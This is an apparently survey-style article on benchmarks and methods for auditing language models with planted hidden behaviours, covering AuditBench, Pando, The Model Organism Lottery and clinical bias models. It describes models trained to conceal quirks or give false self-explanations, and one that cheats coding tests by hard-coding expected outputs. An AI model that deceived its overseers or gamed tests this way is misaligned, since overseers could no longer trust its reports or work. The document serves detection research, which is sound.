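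Repeating a run 16 times shows how reliably the agent succeeds on one model, but it doesn't add new behaviours to the test. The test has only 14 behaviours, so a tool that takes one of them from never found to always found raises its overall score by about seven percentage points. Tools also have hardly any room to help with some behaviours, such as a strong concern for animal welfare, which the agent found in 60 of 64 runs by chatting alone.

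### From evidence to a correct answer

A tool's output may point clearly to the planted behaviour without improving the agent's final answer. *AuditBench* calls this the tool-to-agent gap. It measured the quality of the output separately, by running each tool on fixed prompts without the agent. In one test, a language model was given all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In another, a judge that had been told the behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. The second test is more lenient, because recognising a clue is easier when you know the answer.

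One reason for the gap is that agents underuse their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered the text completion tool, they never called it. On document-trained models, the scaffolded version of the tool reliably revealed some behaviours that agents with the ordinary version found in only about 15% of runs. The agents also used prefilling badly. They often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway, although the tool is meant to elicit unusual answers. The scaffolded tools avoid both problems because they don't depend on the agent to write many good inputs.

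A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that read summaries of Petri's conversations questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. Half of these agents used their questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which hardly ever came up otherwise. With Petri, the number of successful runs out of 64 rose from 17 to 41 for one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 for animal welfare. Honesty steering caused a similar problem by making models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

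The third reason is that agents struggle to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder found a strong clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries described the planted behaviour, a model becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agents took it for sycophancy.

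When an agent does follow up a clue, a tool can make a large difference. One document-trained model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, whose features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two scaffolded prompting tools. However, this example slightly favours the tools, because the model was one of 12 that the team had used to develop them.

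User sampling gave the agent a more direct clue about the model that praised Anthropic researchers. When this model had to write the user's message, it often wrote as somebody who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the team had planted the behaviour.

A low score can also result from how researchers built the tool. In *AuditBench*, honesty steering adds a fixed vector computed from a single pair of honest and dishonest answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used a new set of contrasting examples and applied the vector differently. On document-trained models, its version found 83 to 91% of the hidden behaviours, compared with 35 to 39% for the original tool and 42 to 44% without steering. The original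 result is therefore much weaker evidence against honesty steering in general than against that implementation.

### Controlling what the model says about itself

*Pando*, from April 2026, addresses a different weakness of such scores, which it calls the elicitation confounder. If a tool helps an agent find a hidden behaviour, the tool may have extracted information from the model's internals that nobody could have obtained by asking, or it may just have been a convenient way to get the model to reveal the behaviour in its output. For example, steering changes a model's activations, but if the steered model then describes its hidden behaviour, the useful evidence is still the model's output.

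To separate the two, *Pando* controlled what its models say about themselves. Each of the 720 models makes yes-or-no decisions according to a randomly generated decision tree. For example, one model might classify a request as a policy violation if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Each input has ten fields, such as the level of oversight, and each tree uses one to four of them.

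A third of the models learned to give the true reason after their answer. Another third learned to give a false reason, which the team took from a second tree that shared no fields with the first. The rest learned to give only the answer and usually produce nothing useful when asked to explain it. There are 20 models for each combination of explanation type, tree depth and decision problem (buying a car, choosing a film or spotting a policy violation).

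The investigator has much less freedom than in *AuditBench*. It receives ten random inputs with the model's answers, and possibly the output of one tool on those same inputs. GPT-5.1 writes a hypothesis about the rule the model follows, and GPT-4.1 applies this rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the share of the model's answers on the new inputs that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly. The investigator cannot query the model further, so a tool can't gain an advantage by prompting better queries.

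### A limit on what internal access can add

*Pando* includes a mathematical bound on how much a tool can help. Let $D$ be the ten inputs with their answers, $V$ the model's explanation, $X$ a new input, $Y$ the model's answer to it, and $W$ the tool's output. Call the accuracy of the best possible predictor of $Y$ that sees $D$, $V$ and $X$ $A_{\text{without}}$, and the accuracy of the best one that also sees $W$ $A_{\text{with}}$. The tool can't lower the best achievable accuracy, and the most it can add is

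$$A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}\le\sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}{2}}$$

The conditional mutual information $I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)$ measures how much $W$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, on average, for somebody who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. Its unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

Suppose that two rules fit the ten examples equally well and give different answers on 20% of new inputs. The model gives no explanation. Without the tool, the best predictor is right on the 80% where the rules agree and on half of the rest, so its accuracy is 90%. If the tool shows which rule is correct, accuracy rises to 100%. The tool provides one bit, or 0.693 nats, on a fifth of the inputs and nothing on the others, so the average is 0.139 nats. The bound is therefore

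$$\sqrt{0.139/2}\approx 0.26$$

The tool could add at most 26 percentage points, and it adds 10. If the model had truthfully stated its rule, the predictor would have learned nothing new from the tool, so the mutual information and the possible gain would both be zero.

The proof starts from the probability $\eta$ that the answer is yes, given everything the predictor knows. The best guess is right with probability $\tfrac12+|\eta-\tfrac12|$. If the tool's output changes $\eta$ to $\eta'$, the average gain in accuracy can't exceed the average of $|\eta'-\eta|$. Pinsker's inequality limits each change to the square root of half the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities of the answer. The average divergence is the mutual information, and the square root is concave, so the average gain is at most the square root of half the mutual information. In the example, this last step causes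 most of the overestimate because all the information falls on a fifth of the inputs.

The bound applies only to ideal predictors. A real agent may overlook something in the ten examples, so a tool that only presents the same information more clearly could raise the agent's score even though the mutual information is zero. A measured gain therefore does not prove that a tool found information unavailable from the examples and the explanation.

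### What the tools added in Pando

The table gives the average percentage of answers predicted correctly. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of roughly two points either way.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
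| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The model's explanation of itself, when true, was more useful than any internal tool. When the explanation was missing or false, the two gradient-based methods added about three to five points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which follows contributions from feature to feature through the network, did not reliably help.

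A gradient measures how much an output would change if an input changed slightly. *Pando* applies this to the difference $\Delta(x)$ between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". With $e_t$ the list of numbers that represents token $t$ at the model's input, the importance of a field is

$$\sum_{t\in\text{field}}\left\lVert\frac{\partial \Delta(x)}{\partial e_t}\right\rVert_2$$

If the words describing a car's price have a large total and those describing its colour have a small one, the decision is probably more sensitive to price. Relevance patching, which uses a modified gradient calculation, worked better.

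To find out why the other tools failed, *Pando* examined the importance scores for five fields in the car problem across 80 models. It measured how much of the variation in these scores came from the field's identity, how much from its value, and how much from whether the model's rule used it. With relevance patching, the field's identity explained 3% of the variation, and whether the rule used it explained another 56%. With the logit lens, identity explained 47% and use in the rule only 2%.

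So the logit lens may give "brand" a high score in model after model because the input mentions brands, whether or not the decision depends on them. Its output still correctly reflects something in the activations, but it doesn't help predict the decision. Scores from sparse autoencoder features also did no better than chance at separating the fields in the rule from the others, even when the team used gradients to select the features.

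Gradients helped the investigator find the right fields much more than they helped it make correct predictions. The F1 score here compares the fields in the investigator's rule with those in the true tree, counting both wrong fields and missing ones. When models gave no explanation, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%, while accuracy rose by less than five points. The difference was largest for trees that used four fields, where F1 rose from 34.0% to 56.7% but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Such a tree makes 15 comparisons, many with their own numerical thresholds, and ten examples aren't enough to work them all out. A method can therefore supply correct information that hardly improves the final answer, even when the investigator uses it well.

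The size of the gain also depends on how much the investigator can learn without the tool. With only three examples, relevance patching added about ten points where explanations were absent or false. With more examples, all the methods improved and the gaps between them narrowed.

Another comparison suggests that GPT-5.1 did not make full use of the examples. A simple program that generates many decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and takes a vote scored 77.1% when there was no explanation and 78.5% when the explanation was false. The second score was about the same as relevance patching's, even though the program doesn't use the model's internals. The program has the unfair advantage of knowing that the rule is a tree, but its result means that part of the gain from gradients could come from making up for the agent's weak reasoning.

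The team also spent about $600 on having a coding agent try to improve the investigator over about 25 hours. The agent tested 78 variants, including new combinations of tools and better prompts, and gained only one or two points over relevance patching. It repeatedly tried sparse autoencoder features and found no way to make them useful, so poor prompting is a less likely explanation for their failure.

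*Pando* suits gradients unusually well. Every input has ten named fields, the output is a single yes or no, and the rule depends directly on those fields, so measuring sensitivity to each part of the input comes close to measuring the label itself. Sparse autoencoders might do better at revealing an unexpected subject, as they did with AI regulation. The models are also small, with two billion weights. The results are good evidence about how well methods recover a decision rule from a few fixed examples, but weaker evidence about how well they find hidden behaviour in an open-ended search.

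### What the two scores give credit for

*Pando* comes closer to isolating the method's contribution. Every tool runs on the same inputs and the same agent reads the results, so a difference in score must come from what the tool's output adds for that agent. In *AuditBench*, the agent decides whether to use the tool, how often, and what to ask next, so the score covers the whole investigation, including time lost to bad leads. This makes *AuditBench* a fairer test of tools meant to suggest where to look, because the agent in *Pando* cannot act on a suggestion.

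The choice of agent affects both scores, and the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might notice clues it missed. The *AuditBench* team expects better agents to depend less on scaffolding. But a stronger agent would probably also find more behaviours by chatting, which would leave less for any tool to add.

*AuditBench* also needs a judge to decide whether a guess matches the label, and what counts as a match can change the result considerably. *Distill to Detect* (2026) reused the *AuditBench* agent to look for planted preferences, and counted a run as successful only if the final report named the exact preference, such as one for owls. But it also told the agent to look for some kind of preference, which makes the search easier, so its success rates are not comparable with those of *AuditBench*. *Pando*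 doesn't need a judge to match guesses to labels because it scores predictions against the model's actual answers, although GPT-4.1 can still make mistakes when it applies the rule.

An investigator can't be expected to find a behaviour that hardly ever appears. *AuditBench* checked that all 56 of its main models showed their behaviour more often than the unmodified Llama. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) were stricter with the smaller Qwen versions of the models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They decided in advance how clearly a model had to show its behaviour, and kept only the seven that met this standard. A tool could fail on one of the others because the model doesn't show its behaviour clearly enough, rather than because of a flaw in the tool.

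In *AuditBench*, the hardest factor to separate out is how easily the model reveals its behaviour when asked. The benchmark subtracts what the agent achieves through ordinary chat, but its best tools are better ways of getting the model to produce revealing text. *Pando* objects that *AuditBench* limits neither the number of questions nor what the models can explain, so a gain from an internal tool might also come from better questioning. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction harder still, because its method needs access to the weights but uses what the model says as evidence. The method trains an extra adapter that makes modified models describe their own behaviour, and it reached 59% on the earlier *AuditBench* models, against 53% for the next-best tool.

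The objection matters little to an auditor who only wants to find the behaviour, since a true disclosure is as useful as a feature. It does matter for deciding whether an interpretability method would still work on a model that had learned to explain itself falsely. *AuditBench* models mostly withhold the truth, but a third of *Pando*'s models give confident, wrong explanations. On those models, the agent did slightly worse with the explanation than without it.

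## How the training recipe changes what a method finds

In *AuditBench*, the agent found a behaviour more often when the model had learned it from synthetic documents than when it had learned it from demonstrations. *The Model Organism Lottery*, from July 2026, tests how much the choice of training recipe matters. The team planted three harmless quirks in two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, using up to seven recipes for each quirk, and checked whether the same methods could find the quirk every time. They released 61 trained models and another 96 that learned a quirk by imitating a model that already had it.

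### Seven ways to plant a quirk

The three quirks are a set of eight false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian dishes, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

Six of the recipes change a finished model. They use demonstrations, synthetic documents or preference pairs, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text. The seventh, integrated training, builds the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how a developer might train in a quirk by accident. OLMo's developers published its training data and procedure, so the team could alter a small part of the data and rerun one stage, preference training on about 378,000 pairs of answers. For the Italian food quirk, they rewrote the preferred answer in about 1.2% of the pairs. For Gemma, they added a preference stage with OLMo's data to the finished model, which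 is a rougher imitation of original training.

The team then applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a newer variant called the Jacobian lens. To allow for the different format of the middle layers, the Jacobian lens first estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final activations, on average over many texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

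It then computes $W_U J_\ell h_\ell$, whereas the logit lens computes $W_U h_\ell$. In the main tests, all four methods worked on the difference between the modified model's activations and those of an earlier checkpoint without the quirk. With oracles and steering, an investigator had to guess the quirk, which is harder than the task used for the two lenses, where a judge who already knew the quirk picked out the relevant tokens.

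### Why the quirks had to be equally strong

If one recipe makes a model mention submarines in 80% of military conversations and another in 20%, a method will probably find the first quirk more easily, whatever the recipes did inside the model. The team therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the versions of a quirk had similar expression rates. They measured the rates on 435 prompts that should trigger the quirk, with a language model as judge. These are the results for the OLMo models in the main analysis:

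| Quirk | Unmodified model | Modified versions |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about cakes | 3.2% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2–14.5% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 74.9–80.5% |

The rates for Italian food match less closely than they appear to. The highest is more than one and a half times the lowest, although all of them are within about five percentage points of each other.

Models with equal expression rates can also differ in other ways. The submarine models trained on documents had about the right expression rate, but an investigator could often guess the OLMo versions' quirk from ordinary answers on unrelated subjects. The team left them out of the main analysis because an internal method's success on them would have been weak evidence for the method.

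Most earlier collections of model organisms did not match models on how often they show the behaviour, so differences in that frequency may explain part of why one recipe was reported to give more readable models than another.

### What the methods found

Recovery still varied a great deal, most clearly with the logit lens on the submarine models. The last two columns show how much probability the lens gave to quirk-related tokens at OLMo's last two layers.

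| Recipe | Expression rate | Next-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated training | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Preference pairs alone | 74.9% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations alone | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

In the last layer, the quirk was about 20 times as visible in the model trained on demonstrations alone as in the integrated model, even though the integrated model mentioned submarines slightly more often. One layer earlier, the quirk was least visible in the model trained on demonstrations alone, so looking only at that layer would have led to the opposite conclusion about demonstrations.

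The rankings didn't carry over to the other quirks either. The logit lens worked best on the models trained on documents for the cake quirk and on those trained on preferences for the Italian food quirk, though the Italian food probabilities were so small that some of them may be noise. To estimate the noise, the team applied the judge for one quirk to models with another quirk and recorded how often it still marked tokens as relevant.

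Changing the base model sometimes changed the ranking too. OLMo and Gemma gave similar rankings for Italian food but quite different ones for cakes. The source of the training data also mattered. The team had adapted the submarine data from existing conversations. When they replaced it with newly generated data, the quirk became harder to find, even though the model expressed it at a similar rate. How much harder depended on the recipe and the method.

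The team trained each OLMo cake model with three different orders of the training data, and the order affected the results much less than the recipe did. This suggests that the differences between recipes aren't just luck in training. The evidence would be stronger with another quirk, because the methods found so little in the cake models that the scores had little room to vary.

The most consistent result is that, for every quirk and both base models, the version with integrated training had about the lowest or second-lowest score with oracles and with steering. The oracles' average accuracy was 10.8% on integrated models, compared with 41.1% on all the trained models. The logit lens gave one exception, on the Italian food quirk.

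The team also tried pretrained sparse autoencoders on the Gemma models. On unrelated prompts, only one of 12 models scored above the noise level. They tested only one dictionary at one layer, so this is weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in general.

### Distilled models

The remaining 96 models learned their quirks through distillation, each from a teacher built on the other base model. The team trained each student until it expressed the quirk about as often as its teacher. Most teachers were the trained models, and the rest were unmodified models given written instructions to show the quirk.

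The oracles' accuracy was 16.3% on students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% on the trained models themselves. It also depended on how the teacher had learned:

| Teacher's training | Oracle accuracy on the students |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs, including integrated training | 5.6% |
| Synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Demonstrations | 28.9% |

A student of an ordinary preference-trained teacher was thus about as hard to interpret as a model with the quirk built into its original training. It also took much less compute to make. An integrated run took four high-end processors about four hours, while each of the other fine-tuning runs took one processor about half an hour.

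The team suggests that ordinary model organisms are easy to interpret partly because their training data has an unnatural style. The student learns from answers in the teacher's usual style, so it may not pick up the unnatural one. If so, some methods have been detecting traces of the training recipe, much as the knockout profiles partly reflected the chromosome cut.

The students of instructed teachers fit this explanation less well. They also learned from a model's own answers, but the oracles did well on many of them. Some of these students showed the quirk in up to 3.2% of their answers in unrelated conversations, and an investigator could sometimes guess it from ordinary output. That may be why the oracles could read them easily. Still, distillation alone evidently doesn't guarantee a difficult test.

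### Whether mixing hides the signal

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the readable traces. Mixing had much less consistent effects in *The Model Organism Lottery*. Across eight pairs of OLMo models, it substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy in two, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. Mixing the students' data lowered accuracy by an average of 17.4 percentage points for students of demonstration-trained teachers and raised it by 9.8 points for students of document-trained ones.

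One possible reason is that the later team trained its mixed models until their expression rates matched those of the unmixed models. In the earlier experiment, adding unrelated text also weakened the models' belief in the false facts. The later team's mixed preference-trained cake model saw 13,504 examples, half of them about cakes, while the unmixed one saw 2,688. The mixed model therefore had about two and a half times as much training on cakes, which could have restored some of the signal. This can't be the whole explanation, since two of the three models in the earlier experiment kept much of their belief while the traces faded.

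The training also differed in other ways. The earlier experiment used only synthetic documents, mixed with web text. The later one covered three kinds of training, and for demonstrations and preference pairs it mixed in conversations from a dataset in which about 36% of the entries were duplicates. For its document-trained OLMo cake models, it used at most 1,440 texts, compared with 40,000 false-fact documents in the earlier experiment. Mixing was also not the only difference within every pair. For Italian food, the mixed preference-trained OLMo model had ten times the learning rate of the unmixed one, because the team tuned each model separately to reach the right expression rate.

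The two teams also looked for the quirk in different ways. The earlier one used the Activation Difference Lens, and mixing should weaken exactly the constant shift that this method detects. An oracle may pick up other information. Wang and colleagues later ran the Activation Difference Lens on the same eight pairs of OLMo models, which helps to separate the choice of method from the rest. These are the shares of tokens that their judge considered relevant to the quirk:

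| Quirk and training | Unmixed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cakes, documents | 22.5% | 25.2% |
| Cakes, preference pairs | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Cakes, demonstrations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Italian food, documents | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Italian food, preference pairs | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Italian food, demonstrations | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Submarines, preference pairs | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Submarines, demonstrations | 3.1% | 0.2% |

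Mixing removed nearly all of the trace in three of the four pairs where it was noticeable, as the earlier report would predict. The other four pairs had almost no trace to remove. So the choice of method probably explains a good part of the disagreement. But the strongest trace, in the cake models trained on documents, survived, even though the earlier experiment had also used false beliefs from documents. The reason must lie somewhere in the training, but neither team varied the possible causes one at a time.

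### Checking the rest of the model

Planting a behaviour can damage a model in ways that the expression rate doesn't measure. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed checking whether the model shows the behaviour only when it should, whether it has kept its general abilities, and whether its outputs and activations still look natural.

They measure general ability with MMLU, a set of exam questions, and MT-Bench, in which a judge model grades the answers to 80 conversational questions. They divide each score by the base model's, so a score of 1 means no loss of ability on that test. For models in a specialist field, they also measure accuracy in that field.

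There are two tests of naturalness. In one, a judge has to tell the modified model's maths solutions from the base model's. If the judge is right in a fraction $d$ of cases, the score is

$$\min\big(2(1-d),\,1\big)$$

A judge who guesses has $d=0.5$, which gives a perfect score of 1. A judge who is right 77% of the time gives a score of 0.46. The other test, the Activation Difference Lens, is scored by the share of irrelevant tokens.

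A realistic model can still score low in the maths test, because developers often train a model to write differently, and a judge could then tell it from the previous version. The test is more useful for spotting side effects that come from planting the behaviour but are unrelated to it.

### Damage in released models

Wang and colleagues tested 80 of the *Pando* models, which had learned to give yes-or-no decisions without explanations. On average, these models kept 86% of the base model's MT-Bench score, and the judge recognised their maths solutions about 77% of the time. In versions with unrelated text mixed in, the MT-Bench score fell from 7.5 out of 10 to about 4.7 with web text and 5.9 with chat data, and the judge recognised nearly all their solutions. The team tested only three models of each kind, but the drops were large and similar in all of them.

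They then retrained the 80 models on preference pairs, using the same base model and decision rules. Each retrained model had to follow its rule on at least 95% of held-out inputs, the standard that *Pando* had set. MT-Bench scores recovered to about 7.0, and the judge's accuracy fell to 53–58%, depending on how complicated the rules were.

Some of the OLMo models showed similar damage. Training on demonstrations mixed with ordinary conversations lowered MT-Bench scores from 5.3 to around 3.9, a larger drop than training on the demonstrations alone caused. It seems odd that adding ordinary conversations would make a model worse at conversation, but duplicates in the added data may be partly responsible.

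Arcadia Alignment's informal audit *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (Daniel Tan and colleagues, June 2026) reached similar conclusions about other collections. It covered models from *AuditBench*, models with emergent misalignment, and models trained to play a character, such as a poetic or loving one. Most did well on MMLU but got worse at following precise instructions and at predicting web text. Nearly all also became less consistent in their preferences between outcomes, which Tan and colleagues expect to matter for any model that must pursue goals.

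Two of the faults were easy to see. One *AuditBench* model, based on a Qwen model that normally reasons before answering, used its reasoning section correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. Some models also repeated their training data unprompted. The synthetic documents described a fictional AI called PRISM-4, and when a model trained to flatter its users was asked what inspired the author of an unspecified book, it answered that it was PRISM-4's communication patterns. Of 18,584 completions from such Qwen models, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of that group also described the model's hidden behaviour as if it were an established fact, which means about 3% of all completions revealed the behaviour without being asked about it.

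Several readers disputed parts of the audit. One of the *AuditBench* researchers replied that they had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, which probably explains the broken reasoning sections. The researcher added that the benchmark's main results come from Llama models. Another commenter pointed out that a model trained to be poetic can't be expected to follow precise instructions as well as before, and that the drops on MMLU were small. The commenter thought the models were still good assistants, but that their quirks were too conspicuous for a realistic auditing test.

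That milder criticism is still serious for a library. In the same discussion, independent researchers described a tool that has a model write many completions and picks out those to which a reference model assigns a much lower probability. They said that an auditor with this tool detected 73% of the *AuditBench* behaviours on average, and nearly all of those in the document-trained models. A model that was trying to hide something probably wouldn't reproduce its training data, so success with this tool is weak evidence of how well an auditor would do against such a model.

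### The clinical models and merging

Wang and colleagues also built new models that met their own criteria, choosing biases that a medical model might plausibly pick up in training. Besides the model that favours rheumatoid arthritis in women, one recommends aggressive treatment for young patients, and another favours low doses for Asian patients. All start from Llama 3.1 8B.

The training data for each bias had 1,500 cases with the trigger and 500 in which the patient belonged to a different group. In half of the trigger cases, the biased answer was medically wrong, so the model could not succeed by always giving the correct answer and ignoring the patient's group. The biased answer was correct in the other half so that the model would not lose too much of its medical knowledge.

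The team made 603 candidate models with different recipes and settings, and 163 of them counted as successes. An age or race model succeeded if it chose the biased answer in at least 60% of cases with the trigger and at most 30% of cases without it. For the arthritis bias, the limits were 75% and 5%.

Among these, the models trained on preference pairs kept more of their medical accuracy than those trained directly on the biased answers, by 10 to 17% of the base model's accuracy. The reason is still unknown. Preference training penalizes moving away from the starting model, which seemed the likely explanation, but adding a similar penalty to ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed medical accuracy. The team's preference training also differed from the standard kind by including a term that directly rewards the preferred answer. When they left that term out for the age bias, the average expression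 rate fell from 63% to 17%, and 43% of the responses contained no readable answer.

Mixing in chat data made the models' reasoning easier to recognise in all six comparisons. The models had picked up the style of the chat data; with one dataset, bullet lists appeared in 11% of their maths solutions, compared with 1.5% for the base model. The team therefore advises against mixing in chat data unless there is a particular reason to. The Activation Difference Lens found almost no trace in these models even without mixing, so mixing had little to remove. The advice depends on which kind of damage matters most. Among the age models trained on preference pairs, those with chat data kept an average of 94% of the base model's medical accuracy, compared with 88% for those without.

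The third recommendation is to merge the trained model back toward its base by averaging their weights, $W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{base}}+q\,W_{\text{trained}}$. Training adds the behaviour but also damages some of the base model's abilities, and lowering $q$ can reduce both effects. The useful range of $q$ is where the damage shrinks faster than the behaviour. In one age-biased model, the expression rate was 72% at $q=1$ and about the same at $q=0.8$, but fell below the required 60% at $q=0.6$. Lowering $q$ across the tested range raised the model's medical accuracy from 82% to 97% of the base model's, and the naturalness of its reasoning from 0.91 to 1.

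Merged models had the best combined score for all three biases, but the average improvement over preference training alone was only about 0.01 for age and 0.005 or less for the other two, where there was little damage left to repair. Merging would probably help models with heavier damage more, such as the original *Pando* ones.

### Auditing the clinical models

The team then had an agent investigate all 163 models. The agent saw ten of each model's answers and could question the model further, with or without an internal tool. A judge graded the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5. The agent did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias.

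The main reason seems to be that some models' written reasoning mentions their bias. For models with the race bias, the reasoning mentioned it in 79% of the cases where they chose the biased answer, compared with 44% for the arthritis bias and 9% for the age bias. Across the models, this rate correlated strongly with the agent's success without internal tools (rank correlation 0.79).

Internal tools helped with the race bias, which was already the easiest to find. With the age bias, steering toward honesty lowered the average grade by 0.21. In one case, the steered model mentioned lithium, which wasn't in the patient's notes. The agent took this for a link between bipolar disorder and lithium, spent one whole investigation on it, and didn't test the patient's age in any of its three attempts.

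Wang and colleagues' results support a more limited claim than their conclusion that a model's validation scores predict how visible its bias will be, because the direction of the relationship varied. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the bias of race models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49) but less about the bias of arthritis models with better chat quality (−0.40). Of the 60 correlations between a validation score and the agent's grade, only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The 163 models are also far from independent, since they share three biases and many differ only in their settings or in how far they were merged. Given these results, a validation score can't be used to predict whether a new planted behaviour will be easy or hard to find.

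### Too easy to read, or too damaged?

Wang and colleagues compared 19 of the OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their abilities. How much it revealed had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU scores and 0.61 with MT-Bench scores. If narrow training leaves traces that make a behaviour too easy to read, one would expect the opposite, because models closer to their base should be harder to read.

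Differences in what each team measured explain most of the apparent conflict. The traces of narrow training show up when a method subtracts the base model's activations, which makes even a small constant shift visible. The correlation with ability appeared only when the lens was applied to the modified model's activations alone. When it was applied to the difference between the two models' activations, the correlations were 0.16 with MMLU and 0.01 with MT-Bench.

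"Closer to the base model" can also mean closer in ability or closer in activations, and a model can be one without the other. The cake models trained on documents had nearly the same MMLU and MT-Bench scores as their base, yet they had the strongest traces of all. The models trained on demonstrations mixed with chat data had lost much of their conversational ability but had almost no trace. Among the 19 models, how natural the activations looked had almost no correlation (0.01) with what the lens revealed when applied to the model alone.

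The correlation with ability is also only weak evidence that ability itself makes a quirk more readable. It comes from only 19 models, and most of it reflects the difference between the nine trained on preferences and the ten trained in other ways. The preference-trained models usually had both better abilities and more readable quirks, but preference training may cause each separately. The effect was also tiny in absolute terms. In the original team's measurements, tokens related to a quirk never received more than about 0.08% of the probability without subtraction, but received up to 69% with it.

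The retrained *Pando* models provide somewhat better evidence, though only after Wang and colleagues had dealt with a misleading correlation among the 80 original models. With nearly every tool, rules were easier to recover from models with better abilities. But the same was true for an agent that saw only ten of the model's answers and so couldn't have benefited from its chat ability. This is probably because simple rules are both easier to guess and less damaging to train into a model. Once the team controlled for the simplicity of the rules, the correlations faded.

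They avoided this problem by comparing each original model with its retrained version, which follows the same rule. The logit lens tended to improve more where retraining had restored more general ability. Changes in the four validation scores accounted for 25% of the variation in its improvement, beyond what the depth of the decision trees explained. Circuit tracing showed a less reliable relationship, and none of the other seven approaches showed one that survived correction for multiple tests. For relevance patching, the best internal tool in the original study, larger gains in chat quality, if anything, went with smaller gains in accuracy.

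Merging could provide a more direct test. The age-biased model showed its bias about equally often at $q=1$ and $q=0.8$, but it was less damaged at $q=0.8$. Because the recipe, data and expression rate are nearly the same for both versions, running the same tools on each would show whether reducing the damage makes the planted behaviour easier to detect.

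## Real differences outside the label, and changes nobody planted

Planting one behaviour usually changes other things about a model. The label lists only the planted behaviour, so scoring against it can penalise a method for reporting another real change.

Suppose a method reports ten differences between a modified model and its base. One is the planted behaviour, six are real side effects of the training, and three are spurious. The method's precision, the share of reported differences that are correct, is 10% by the label but actually 70%. Suppose a second method reports two differences, the planted one and a spurious one. Its precision is 50% either way, so scoring by the label ranks it well above the first method, which is actually more precise.

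Missed findings are easier to score. If the model clearly shows the planted behaviour and the method doesn't report it, the method has missed it, whatever else it reports. Researchers can therefore use a library to estimate fairly well how often a method misses planted changes, but not how many side effects it misses, because nobody has a list of those.

A null modification, in which researchers train a model without planting anything, helps only partly. If the training data contain short answers, the model will probably give shorter answers anyway, and a method that reports this is correct. Comparing the planted model with the null one shows which differences come from the training recipe, but researchers need a separate check to find out whether a reported difference is real.

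### Checking reports without a label

Kempf and colleagues built such a check to compare two diffing methods that need only the models' outputs. They collected both models' answers to 1,000 requests from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots.

In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. Software groups similar differences, and the language model turns each group into a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers". The team discarded groups in which less than 65% of the differences pointed to the same model. In the other method, a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes all the answers, and a sparse autoencoder records which of the reader's features become active. The features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers become the hypotheses. This method therefore analyses the text of the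 answers, without access to the internals of the models that wrote them.

The team then tested each hypothesis on 500 new requests. A judge model saw both answers without knowing which model the hypothesis was about, and chose the answer that fitted it better, or neither. If the judge chose the expected model $n_+$ times and the other model $n_-$ times out of $n$, the frequency and accuracy of the hypothesis are

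$$f=\frac{n_++n_-}{n}\qquad \mathrm{acc}=\frac{n_+}{n_++n_-}$$

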